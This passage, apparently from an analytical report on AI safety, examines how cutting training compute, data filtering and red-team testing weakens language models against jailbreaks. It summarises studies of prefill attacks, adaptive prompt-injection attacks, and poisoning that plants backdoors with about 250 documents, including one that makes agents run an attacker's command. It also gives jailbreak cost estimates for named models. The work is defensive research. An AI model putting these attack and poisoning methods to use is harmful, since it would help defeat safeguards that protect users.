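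Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects a fixed exponent. He tested small open models, using 400 harmful requests for the main experiments and up to 10,000 attempts on each. On a log scale, difficulty followed something close to a bell curve, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred and showed no sign of levelling off. Biroli then fitted his own law and the Beta method to 100 attempts and extrapolated towards 10,000. His law's estimate of the surviving share was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method's was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on the other.

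He also offers a different explanation for the exponential term. In any finite test set, the hardest request eventually dominates what remains, and the survival curve for one request is exponential. When he drew random subsets of his requests, the exponential part began later for larger subsets. If the exponential came only from the models, the size of the test set shouldn't affect where it begins.

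This is good evidence that small test sets can create the effect, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Halder and colleagues. Biroli's theory excludes attacks refined step by step, and Halder and colleagues produced the exponential term with optimised attacks. Each explanation could be right for different attacks. Biroli's absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. In a blind check of one model's answers, a human agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts. His law still extrapolated better than the alternatives when he used a stricter judge.

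Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fit a third kind of curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. They measure the attacker's effort in computing operations so that they can compare attacks that work in different ways. Their curve is therefore not a direct alternative to laws stated in numbers of attempts.

The law chosen for the fit affects whether an extrapolation is too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the exponent rises with more attempts, as Biroli found, a power law fitted to a short test overstates how many requests will survive. Kazdan and colleagues show that a straight-line fit can also predict too few survivors. This happens when the surviving share is the sum of a large, fast-shrinking part and a small, slow-shrinking part, because a short test mostly measures the fast-shrinking part. The researchers recommend modelling the spread of difficulty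 directly and using more of the test attempts on the hardest requests.

The disagreement matters less over a tenfold range, but extrapolating a hundredfold is much riskier. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 text attempts to predict success rates at 10,000. Their average error was 4.4 percentage points, although they tended to underestimate the rates for the models that proved easiest to break.

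Biroli concludes that, for a given average difficulty, a wide spread in difficulty across requests makes a model weaker against brief attacks but safer against very long ones, because a few requests are so hard that even a persistent attacker rarely breaks them. This improves the average over requests under long attacks, but it doesn't help if the goal is for no request in the set to fail, since the easiest requests break first.

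### The logistic success curve

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different curve in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, an investor in a company building trading drones asks a security expert for help. The drones will handle money in a new kind of system, and the company's head plans to think about security later. The investor hopes some advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that such work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points.

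If the odds start at 1,000,000 to 1 against, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against. The chance of success then rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, which is still practically zero. The same fivefold improvement lifts a 15% chance to about 47%, because odds of 15 to 85 become 75 to 85. If each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, the chance of success follows an S-shaped *logistic curve*. The curve also shows how far the chance falls when a cut in effort divides the odds by five.

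| Starting chance | Odds multiplied by five | Odds divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.00002% |
| 15% | 47% | 3% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 90% | 98% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 95% |

A cut does the most damage in the middle of this curve. A project at 50% loses 33 percentage points, while one at 99% loses four and one near 0% can lose almost nothing.

Yudkowsky says the curve often holds, and his numbers are illustrations. The coverage model has a similar S-shape, but its lower part responds differently to effort. With 1,000 routes and 4.6*k* of effort on each, adding one more *k* on each raises the chance of closing everything from 0.004% to 2.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 600. Starting from 9.2*k*, the same addition multiplies the odds by only about three. If a developer's problem is many similar routes, it may therefore need only a moderate amount of extra work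 to go from almost no chance of success to a reasonable one. Extra work may well achieve as little as Yudkowsky suggests if the problem is a leader who doesn't take security seriously, as in the dialogue.

The dialogue also argues that robustness can't be added to a finished system, because every part an attacker can reach has to be robust. The expert optimistically estimates that a new kind of system needs at least 50% more development time or two more years, whichever is less. She adds that a secure product must do less, as with the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, which has far fewer features than Ubuntu. In the coverage model, doing less reduces *n*. A developer that halves its budget and also halves its routes, from 1,000 to 500, still spends 9.2*k* on each and has a 95% chance of closing them all.

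### What softens the fall

The 0.004% figure depends on 1,000 independent routes, a known *k* and an attacker who finds any route left open. Real cases can differ on all three, usually in ways that make protection fall more gradually.

Routes often share a cause. The 100 million attack combinations in FAR.AI's tests came from only 67 building blocks, so they are unlikely to be 100 million separate problems. Suppose the 1,000 routes belong to 20 families of 50, and one fix closes a whole family. If the developer puts 9.2*k* of effort into each family, it has a 99.8% chance of closing every route. With 4.6*k* per family, the chance is 82%. Halving the effort now lowers that chance by 18 percentage points instead of 90.

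Average coverage at 4.6*k* is 99% with or without the families, so ten routes stay open on average. When routes are independent, a handful almost always stay open. Grouping them into families makes failures rarer but larger, because usually no routes stay open but occasionally 50 or more do. This holds only if a fix works for every member of the family. If a developer blocks each building block separately, some combinations may still get through.

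Uncertainty about *k* has a similar effect on what a developer should expect. Suppose the developer thinks *k* is equally likely to be half its best estimate, equal to it or double it. With effort set at 9.2 times the best estimate, the chance of closing all 1,000 independent routes averages 63%. Halving the effort lowers the average to 30%, which is close to a proportional loss. The real curve is as steep as before, but the developer doesn't know where the steep part is. The developer should only trust a precise prediction of a sudden fall if it has measured *k*, for example by repeating adversarial training (training a model on attacks) at several levels of effort.

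A single route that is hard to close can also flatten the upper part of the curve. If one of the 1,000 routes takes ten times as much effort as the others, then at 9.2*k* per route the developer has only a 60% chance of closing that one and a 54% chance of closing them all. Doubling the effort raises the chance of closing them all to 84%. Above the threshold for the ordinary routes, protection depends almost entirely on the hard one, so it rises and falls gradually with effort.

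Finally, an attacker may not find every open route. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one, the developer can leave ten open and still have a 90% chance that the attacker finds none. The threshold falls from 6.9*k* to 2.3*k*. With budgets of 9.2*k*, 4.6*k* and 2.3*k*, the chances of keeping this attacker out are 99.9%, 90% and 37%, so the first halving of the budget lowers the chance by about ten percentage points and the second by 54.

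That advantage shrinks as the number of attackers grows and they share what they find. A hundred such attackers, searching independently, would together find about 63% of the open routes. At 4.6*k*, the chance that they find nothing is about 0.2%. Once one of them publishes a working jailbreak, the others don't need to search.

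## What happens when training compute and data are cut

A developer can measure how protection builds up by saving copies of a model during safety training and attacking each copy. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for *adversarial training*, in which developers find attacks that work on a model and then train it to resist them. The copies differ only in how much of this training they have had, so the results come close to a measured curve of protection against effort.

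### Adversarial training, round by round

The team, most of them at FAR.AI, used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Nearly all the experiments used classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive and deciding which of two conversations is less harmful. A seventh task tested whether text-writing models refuse harmful requests, but the researchers didn't apply adversarial training to those models.

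The evaluation used three automated attacks, each of which adds a short string to the input. One tries random strings, one searches for a string without using the model's internal workings, and the strongest uses those workings to guide its search. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training examples using the current version of the model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary, and saved a copy. Because they made new attacks in every round, the model couldn't succeed just by learning to resist the old ones.

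On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in the first five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Because most of the benefit came early, a developer that skipped the last few rounds would have lost only a few percentage points of protection.

The saved copies may make a cut look slightly worse than it would be. The attacks used in training grew stronger over the rounds, so a copy saved halfway through was trained only on the weaker ones. A developer that knew its budget in advance could introduce strong attacks sooner.

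### How much easier the attack becomes

Howe and colleagues also varied how much computing power the attacker spent. The attack success rate rose smoothly, with no sudden jump at any level of spending. They describe the relation with a curve equivalent to

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *B* × *C*ᵃ

where *r* is the attack success rate, *C* is the attacker's compute, and *B* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. The left side is the odds of success. If *a* is 1, an attacker who spends ten times as much multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a success rate of 2% to about 17%.

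They then compared the two sides' spending. For each amount of adversarial training, they worked out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Roughly,

attacker's compute = constant × (defender's compute)ˢ

and the exponent *s*, which is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic, was below 1 for every model size they studied. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can keep the same success rate without doubling its own. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

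A slope below 1 makes it harder for a defender to keep up with an attacker, but it also means that when the defender's compute is cut, protection falls gradually and by a smaller proportion than the compute. If *s* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the attacker needs 71% as much compute as before when the defender's compute is halved, and 32% as much when it is cut to a tenth. If *a* is 1 and the same trade-off holds at other success rates, the success rate of an attacker with a fixed compute budget would rise from 2% to about 2.8% in the first case and 6% in the second.

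A cut that makes an attack 29% cheaper matters little if the attack already cost only a few cents, because that price was no real obstacle to attackers.

The curves also show an average. The researchers searched hard for a successful attack on each input, which tests that input's worst case, but then averaged the results over all inputs. At a 2% attack success rate, one attacked spam message in 50 still gets through. If the goal is that no message gets through, the model fails at every point on these curves, and the smooth decline in the average is not evidence that a worst-case property would also decline smoothly.

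### Attacks the model wasn't trained on

Real attackers don't have to use the attacks a developer trained against. Howe and colleagues trained models against one attack and tested them against another. Training on the strongest attack gave good protection against the weaker search-based one at every model size. Training on random strings gave much less protection against the strongest attack. For small models, that attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less.

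All the training attacks put the added string at the end of the input, but the researchers also tested other positions. When the test attack put it nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, however much adversarial training it had received. The researchers ran this last test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the failure appeared across model sizes.

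The effort curve therefore depends on which attack a tester uses. Against the family of attacks used in training, and some attacks close to it, protection improves steadily with more training and declines gradually with less. Against attacks far enough outside that family, training adds hardly any protection, so reducing it makes little difference.

The effect of a cut in training compute depends heavily on how the developer distributes it. Suppose a developer trains against ten unrelated families of attack and each succeeds 2% of the time. If halving the compute for every family raises each rate to 2.8%, the average and highest rates are both 2.8%. If the developer instead saves the same amount of compute by dropping five families, and their success rates return to 90%, the average is 46% and the highest is 90%. These figures are invented, and in practice some protection would probably carry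 over between related families, but an attacker who can choose which family to use would be far better off after the second cut.

Saving compute by replacing a strong training attack with one that needs less compute also gives poor results. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from these experiments to find how much training it took to bring the strongest attack's success rate down to 10%. Models trained on the strongest attack reached that target, but models trained on random strings never did, at any size or on any of the four tasks Canale examined. The lowest attack success rates they reached were 15–35%, which is still some protection, but within the range tested, more rounds of training on random strings did not make up for the weakness of the attack.

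### When the model grows and the budget doesn't

A fixed safety budget can become inadequate when the developer moves to a larger model. Canale's main result concerns how much more adversarial training a larger model needs. He registered his analysis plan before looking at any outcomes, which left him less room to choose a method that gives a striking answer.

The analysis covers eight sizes of Pythia spam classifier, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size. The compute needed for protection is the total used to find attacks and train on them until the attack success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next check. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs must also stay within two percentage points of its original level, which excludes models that resist attacks but are useless as classifiers.

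All 16 runs reached the target, and the cost grew as

defence compute = constant × (model size)^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much defence compute. If the developer keeps its safety compute fixed while the model grows tenfold, it has only a quarter of what it needs, which has the same effect as a 75% cut. If it keeps safety compute at a fixed share of pretraining compute (the cost of the model's initial, general training), it has about two and a half times what it needs. For these models, the required share fell from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

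The exponent describes the effect of changing model size, so it doesn't predict the effect of halving the training compute for one model. It may also be too low. To use similar amounts of compute at each size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest of the eight for only five, with attacks that grew stronger more quickly. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the required compute appear to grow more slowly with size. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide for it to be of much use.

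On three other tasks, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49, though one estimate was too uncertain to classify under Canale's rules. All of these results come from small classifiers facing one family of attacks. They are a reason to expect that defence compute can grow more slowly than model size, but the developer of a large chatbot can't use them to calculate how much defence compute it needs.

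Increasing a model's size is a poor substitute for safety training. Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were often harder to attack than smaller ones, but not always. When the task was classifying film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was detecting spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

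### More training can reduce protection

Chatbots go through several stages of training after pretraining, and only some of this training is meant to make them safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how protection changes from stage to stage in ten models from three families. It used *risk-compute curves*, which plot the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average compute the attacker has used per request. A curve that rises slowly means that breaking the model takes a lot of compute.

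The attacks were of three kinds: fixed templates, repeated rewriting by another AI model, and a search guided by the target's internal workings. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request. The Tulu 3 family is especially useful because its developers released the eight-billion-parameter model after every stage of training. After pretraining, the model learned to copy good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to prefer better answers over worse ones (preference training), and finally to give answers that a program could verify as correct (reinforcement learning). The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

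| Stage completed | Templates | Rewriting | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Preference training | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The model was safest after supervised fine-tuning. Each later stage made it easier to break with every attack, and by the end the template attack needed about half as much compute to succeed on half the requests as it had after fine-tuning. If all training after pretraining counts as safety effort, then more effort can make a model less safe.

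Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference training fitted too closely to data with few attacks, and that rewarding only correct answers gave the model less reason to refuse. Their experiment didn't test these explanations separately. It also covered only one family of models at one size, and the later stages have other benefits, so the results don't show that developers should skip those stages. But cutting only the safety work from a late stage can do more harm than cutting the whole stage, because the remaining training may weaken protection the model already had.

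Training aimed at safety had mixed results too. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training raised the compute needed to break half the requests by about 16% for templates and 43% for rewriting. But the guided search broke 67% of requests within ten attempts, up from 36%. The researchers attribute this to the safety training having used attacks written in natural language, whereas the guided search produces strings unlike anything in that training.

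When an attacker can use any of the three attacks, the highest success rate matters most. The extra training lowered it from 98% to 83%, so the training helped overall, even though it made the guided search much more effective. A developer that skipped this training to save money would lose that improvement, but a tester who checked only the guided search would conclude that skipping it had made the model safer.

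The curves are also harder to compare when models differ in size. The guided search needed 20 times as much compute to break half the requests on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version, but much of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times larger. The template attack needed only 2.8 times as much compute, and it still broke 94% of requests on the larger model.

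### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Refusal training can produce an excellent score while protecting very little of an answer. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, called a *token*, and chooses each one according to the request and everything it has written so far. In symbols, it draws token *yₜ* from

*P*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

where *x* is the request. Developers often train a model to make refusal words very likely at the start of its answer to a harmful request. Once the answer has begun with a refusal, the rest usually follows. If the answer begins some other way, the model is continuing a text that already looks like compliance, and refusal becomes less likely. Researchers call safety training *shallow* when it mainly affects these first words.

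An invented example shows why an ordinary refusal test can miss the problem. Model C refuses at the first word 99.9% of the time and never refuses later. Model D refuses at the first word 99% of the time and, when it doesn't, has a 1% chance of breaking off at each of the next 300 words. On direct requests, model C refuses 99.9% of the time and model D about 99.95%. If an attacker gets past the first word, model C never refuses, while model D still breaks off about 95% of the time, although it may have written something harmful by then. A developer that saved money by training model C instead of model D would see almost no change in the refusal rate on direct requests.

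In a *prefill attack*, someone running a model writes the beginning of its answer and lets the model continue. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 types of prefill on 50 models with downloadable weights. They also sent each request the same number of times without a prefill, so that extra attempts alone couldn't explain any difference in results.

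The most effective single type of prefill got most of the six leading models tested to comply with between 74% and more than 90% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant, but trying every type still worked on 75% of requests, compared with close to 100% for nearly all the other models. Some of these models had refused most of the same requests without a prefill. FAR.AI's separate test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, described earlier, found a similar gap between direct requests and a single fixed attack, though shallow training isn't necessarily the cause.

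Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family, and in one family they were less safe. Some newer models resisted better, which suggests that the weakness depends on training and isn't inherent to language models. But prefills adapted to a particular model overcame much of that extra resistance.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop users from setting the beginning of an answer and can filter the rest, but neither measure works on downloaded copies. Deep refusal training is therefore more useful for a downloadable model.

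The study by Struppek and colleagues, like FAR.AI's other tests, covered only finished models, so it can't show how far a developer can reduce refusal training before protection starts to disappear.

### Planted documents and data filters

Cuts to data work can affect safety before refusal training begins. Developers pretrain models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, and an attacker can publish documents there in the hope that some end up in the training data. This is called *data poisoning*. The attacker may want to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they will usually miss the backdoor.

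*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger training sets dilute poisoned data, as developers had some reason to think. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the number of poisoned documents was always 100, 250 or 500. These documents carried a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its prompt.

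The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but it didn't work reliably in any model with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers halved or doubled the clean text for the two smaller sizes, the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack succeeded.

Safety fell abruptly, almost at a threshold. The backdoor barely worked with 100 planted documents but worked well with 250, and the amount of clean text around them made little difference. A data filter's success therefore depends on how many planted documents it misses, but filters are usually scored on the share they catch.

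| Documents planted | Left by a filter that removes 99% | Share it must remove to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

If an attacker plants 25,000 documents, a filter that removes 99% of them leaves 250, which was enough to backdoor every model. Removing 99.6% would leave 100, which was too few. If filtering has the same diminishing returns to effort as closing attack routes did in the earlier calculation, a 17% cut in effort lowers the share of documents removed from 99.6% to 99%.

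Cutting the amount of data has a different effect from cutting the filtering. A developer that trains on a random half of its documents also removes about half of the planted ones, so 200 would become about 100. A developer that filters less to keep more data lets more planted documents through, and the extra clean text won't make up for them.

The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the later training on smaller and more specialised sets of examples. Souly and colleagues tested a more worrying backdoor there, which made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but none of its 161 fine-tuning runs produced a working backdoor with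 fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The threshold evidently depends on the behaviour and the kind of training, so it is not always 250.

The pretraining result has other limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as getting round a model's safeguards. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A developer that cuts clean training short may therefore lose some protection.

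More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful backdoor through all of training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to four billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared, survived. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, the most effective version worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The agents behaved normally without the trigger and did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

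The team also reduced the amount of poison, using a less effective trigger and one training run at each level. The backdoor worked on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, on 0.8% with a tenth of that amount, and on 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents, a two-hundredth of the original amount. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. A filter that removed 99.5% of the original poison would therefore have made this backdoor much weaker without eliminating it.

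The calculation with 25,000 documents therefore fits the gibberish backdoor but shouldn't be applied unchanged to a more complicated one. For the harmful backdoor, 2,500 documents had only a small effect, though that was ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. But Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size, and they trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. They conclude that filters would need to catch nearly everything, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Later safety training is a less dependable fallback, since in Canale's pilot it removed a planted backdoor quickly only when the defender knew the trigger.

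## What happens when testing time and staff are cut

Unlike a cut in training, a cut in testing doesn't weaken the model directly, but testers find fewer flaws, so the developer fixes fewer and knows less about the rest. The test results can therefore look better even though the protection is worse.

Suppose a model has 40 flaws. Each week, the testers find a quarter of those that remain, and the developer fixes them. After eight weeks, the developer has fixed about 36 and four remain. After one week, it has fixed ten and 30 remain. Someone comparing the two test reports would see 36 flaws in one and ten in the other, and could easily think the model tested for only one week was safer.

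*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. It counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,315 confirmed jailbreaks and the newest model, Fable 5.1, had 1,282, which makes Fable 5.1 look slightly safer. But Opus 4.8 faced four kinds of attack and Fable 5.1 only two, because Franco abandoned the third because of its cost and never ran the fourth. On the two kinds that both models faced, Opus 4.8 had 902 jailbreaks and Fable 5.1 had 1,282, or 42% more. Part of that gap may be due to the newer AI model that Franco used to write the attacks on Fable 5.1.

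Attack success rates can mislead when the mix of tests differs. Across all attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, but about 70% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 used fixed disguises that hardly ever work. On the attacks tried on both models, the rates were 5.8% and 8.2%. A developer comparing results from before and after a cut should therefore use only the tests it ran both times.

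### The time and money a jailbreak takes

Measurements of the attacker's effort are harder to misread in this way, as long as testers continue until an attack works. In its December 2025 report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the first system, and more than seven hours for the second. The first attack used a publicly known weakness and the second required a new jailbreak, but they worked about equally well.

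This roughly 40-fold difference applies only to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI doesn't name the systems, which may come from different companies, so the figures don't necessarily show one developer's progress between models. If each figure comes from a single search, luck could also account for much of the gap. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour, search times vary so much that a measured ratio of 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. The second system required a new attack, which is better evidence that it was harder to break.

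These times also show how long a test has to be. Suppose an expert needs seven hours on average to break a certain model, again with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance that the expert finds nothing in *t* hours, and the model passes, is then exp(−*t*/7). The model has a less than 1% chance of passing a 35-hour test, but a 61% chance if the test is cut by 90%, to three and a half hours.

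A developer can end up with too little testing even if it never cuts testing time or staff. One hour of testing is almost always enough to break a model that takes ten minutes to break on average, but has only a 13% chance of breaking one that takes seven hours. As safeguards improve, more models that still have a universal jailbreak will pass the same test. The seven-hour model is safer against hurried attackers, but a reported result of "no universal jailbreak found" doesn't show how much safer.

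AISI found much less progress outside biology and in models with downloadable weights, so a developer that saves time by testing only biological misuse may get its most flattering result. A more capable model also isn't necessarily harder to break, so it still needs testing. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

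*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures effort by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own attack toolkit in July 2026. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the cost at more than $14,000.

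The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the attacker's cost, and it depends on how much testing the researchers did. If they had run half as many attacks and still found nothing, the limit would presumably have been about half as high. Reporting a limit like this is useful because testers who do less work can then claim less. A report of "no jailbreak found" looks the same whether they tried one attack or 1,000.

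The result for Grok 4.5 would have been much less sensitive to a cut in testing. Of the 1,000 random attack combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for that model. With only 100 random combinations, the chance of finding at least one would still have been 99.8%, and with ten it would have been 48%. A small test is often enough to reveal a weak model, so when developers cut testing, they lose the most information about their better-defended models.

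All of these prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort of their own. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices are also for searching with one toolkit, so an attacker who already knows a jailbreak or has a better method may pay much less.

### Weak tests and strong tests

The quality of the attacks can matter more than the hours spent on them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, typically after trying fixed lists of known attacks or general automated attacks run with little computing power. The new team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt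 based on how the defended system responded to earlier ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

The results for prompt injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the choice of test matters. The automated search could make up to 800 attempts per test case. The last column includes only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts needed |
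|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PIGuard (screens text for hidden instructions) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (reruns the task without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON blocked the fixed attack in every case. The adaptive search got past each of them in most cases, but both still gave some protection. PIGuard protected 29% of the cases, and successful attacks against it took more than three times as many attempts as they did without a defence. A developer that used only the fixed attack would greatly overestimate both defences and couldn't tell which was better.

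In 24 of the 32 combinations of model and defence that the researchers report, including models with no added defence, the median number of attempts was more than 20. If the search had stopped at 20, it would have missed at least half of the cases it eventually broke in those combinations. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so cutting the limit from 800 to 200 would have missed far fewer. A large cut can therefore hide few failures if testing was well past the point of diminishing returns, but the same proportional cut from 200 attempts to 50 could hide many.

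Nasr and colleagues also compared the automated search with people, which gives some idea of the effect of cutting staff. Their online competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. Only three people tried every scenario. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Testing with only the best participant would have missed a quarter of the weaknesses that the whole group found. The comparison is rough, though, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

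In one scenario defended by MELON, 0.4% of the submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. If each submission has that chance of succeeding, a team that makes 50 will find nothing 82% of the time, while a team that makes 500 will find nothing 13% of the time. A large group helps partly because it makes more attempts and partly because it is more likely to include someone who thinks of an attack that works.

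These results come from individual defences, many of them academic, so they don't show that every commercial system with several layers would fail as badly. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They accept that filters can still stop unskilled attackers. But the original papers and the retest attacked the same defences, so most of the gap between near 0% and above 90% comes from the stronger testing.

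Franco found a similar gap in much newer models. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, whereas an adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests. The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive search, because each search counts as one attempt however many prompts it tries. But most successful adaptive attacks worked within one or two rounds of rewriting, so the number of tries can't explain the whole difference. A developer short of money could shorten its adaptive attacks and still find most of the successful ones, but if it ran only the fixed disguises, it would measure a success rate at least 50 times lower.

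Cutting the number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous, as Feng and colleagues' results showed earlier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps the request in a fixed fictional scenario. On Vicuna, a small open model, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the fictional attack was allowed only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so they can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of answers. The exact gaps are also uncertain because the test used only 50 requests.

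### Reported cuts to testing

Most of the public evidence that companies have reduced testing comes from the testers themselves. In April 2025 the Financial Times spoke to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, and reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months. If that is right, a test lasting a few days would probably have missed those abilities.

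OpenAI disputed that less time meant worse testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company cited gains from automation, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested unfinished versions of models and had run some of its more expensive misuse tests, which involve giving a model extra training, only on older models. OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were almost identical to the released models, and that no common standard requires the extra training.

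Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing, but it would have to make testing about 26 times faster to offset a cut from six months to one week. If it made each day ten times as productive, the week would still contain only about 40% as much testing as the six months did. Running a fixed list of attacks may well have become more than 26 times faster. Expert searching is less likely to have sped up that much, and in the 2025 competition people still found weaknesses that the automated search missed.

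Outside testers described similar limits at about the same time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated the later models o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time and with only simple software around them. METR expected more work to produce higher scores. It was measuring what the models could do, so scores that were too low would make them look less dangerous than they were.

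AISI staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model for cyberattack tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the text processing it had needed with the earlier setup. A developer that skips those two weeks would underestimate the model, or would have to spend far more on computing to discover the same ability.

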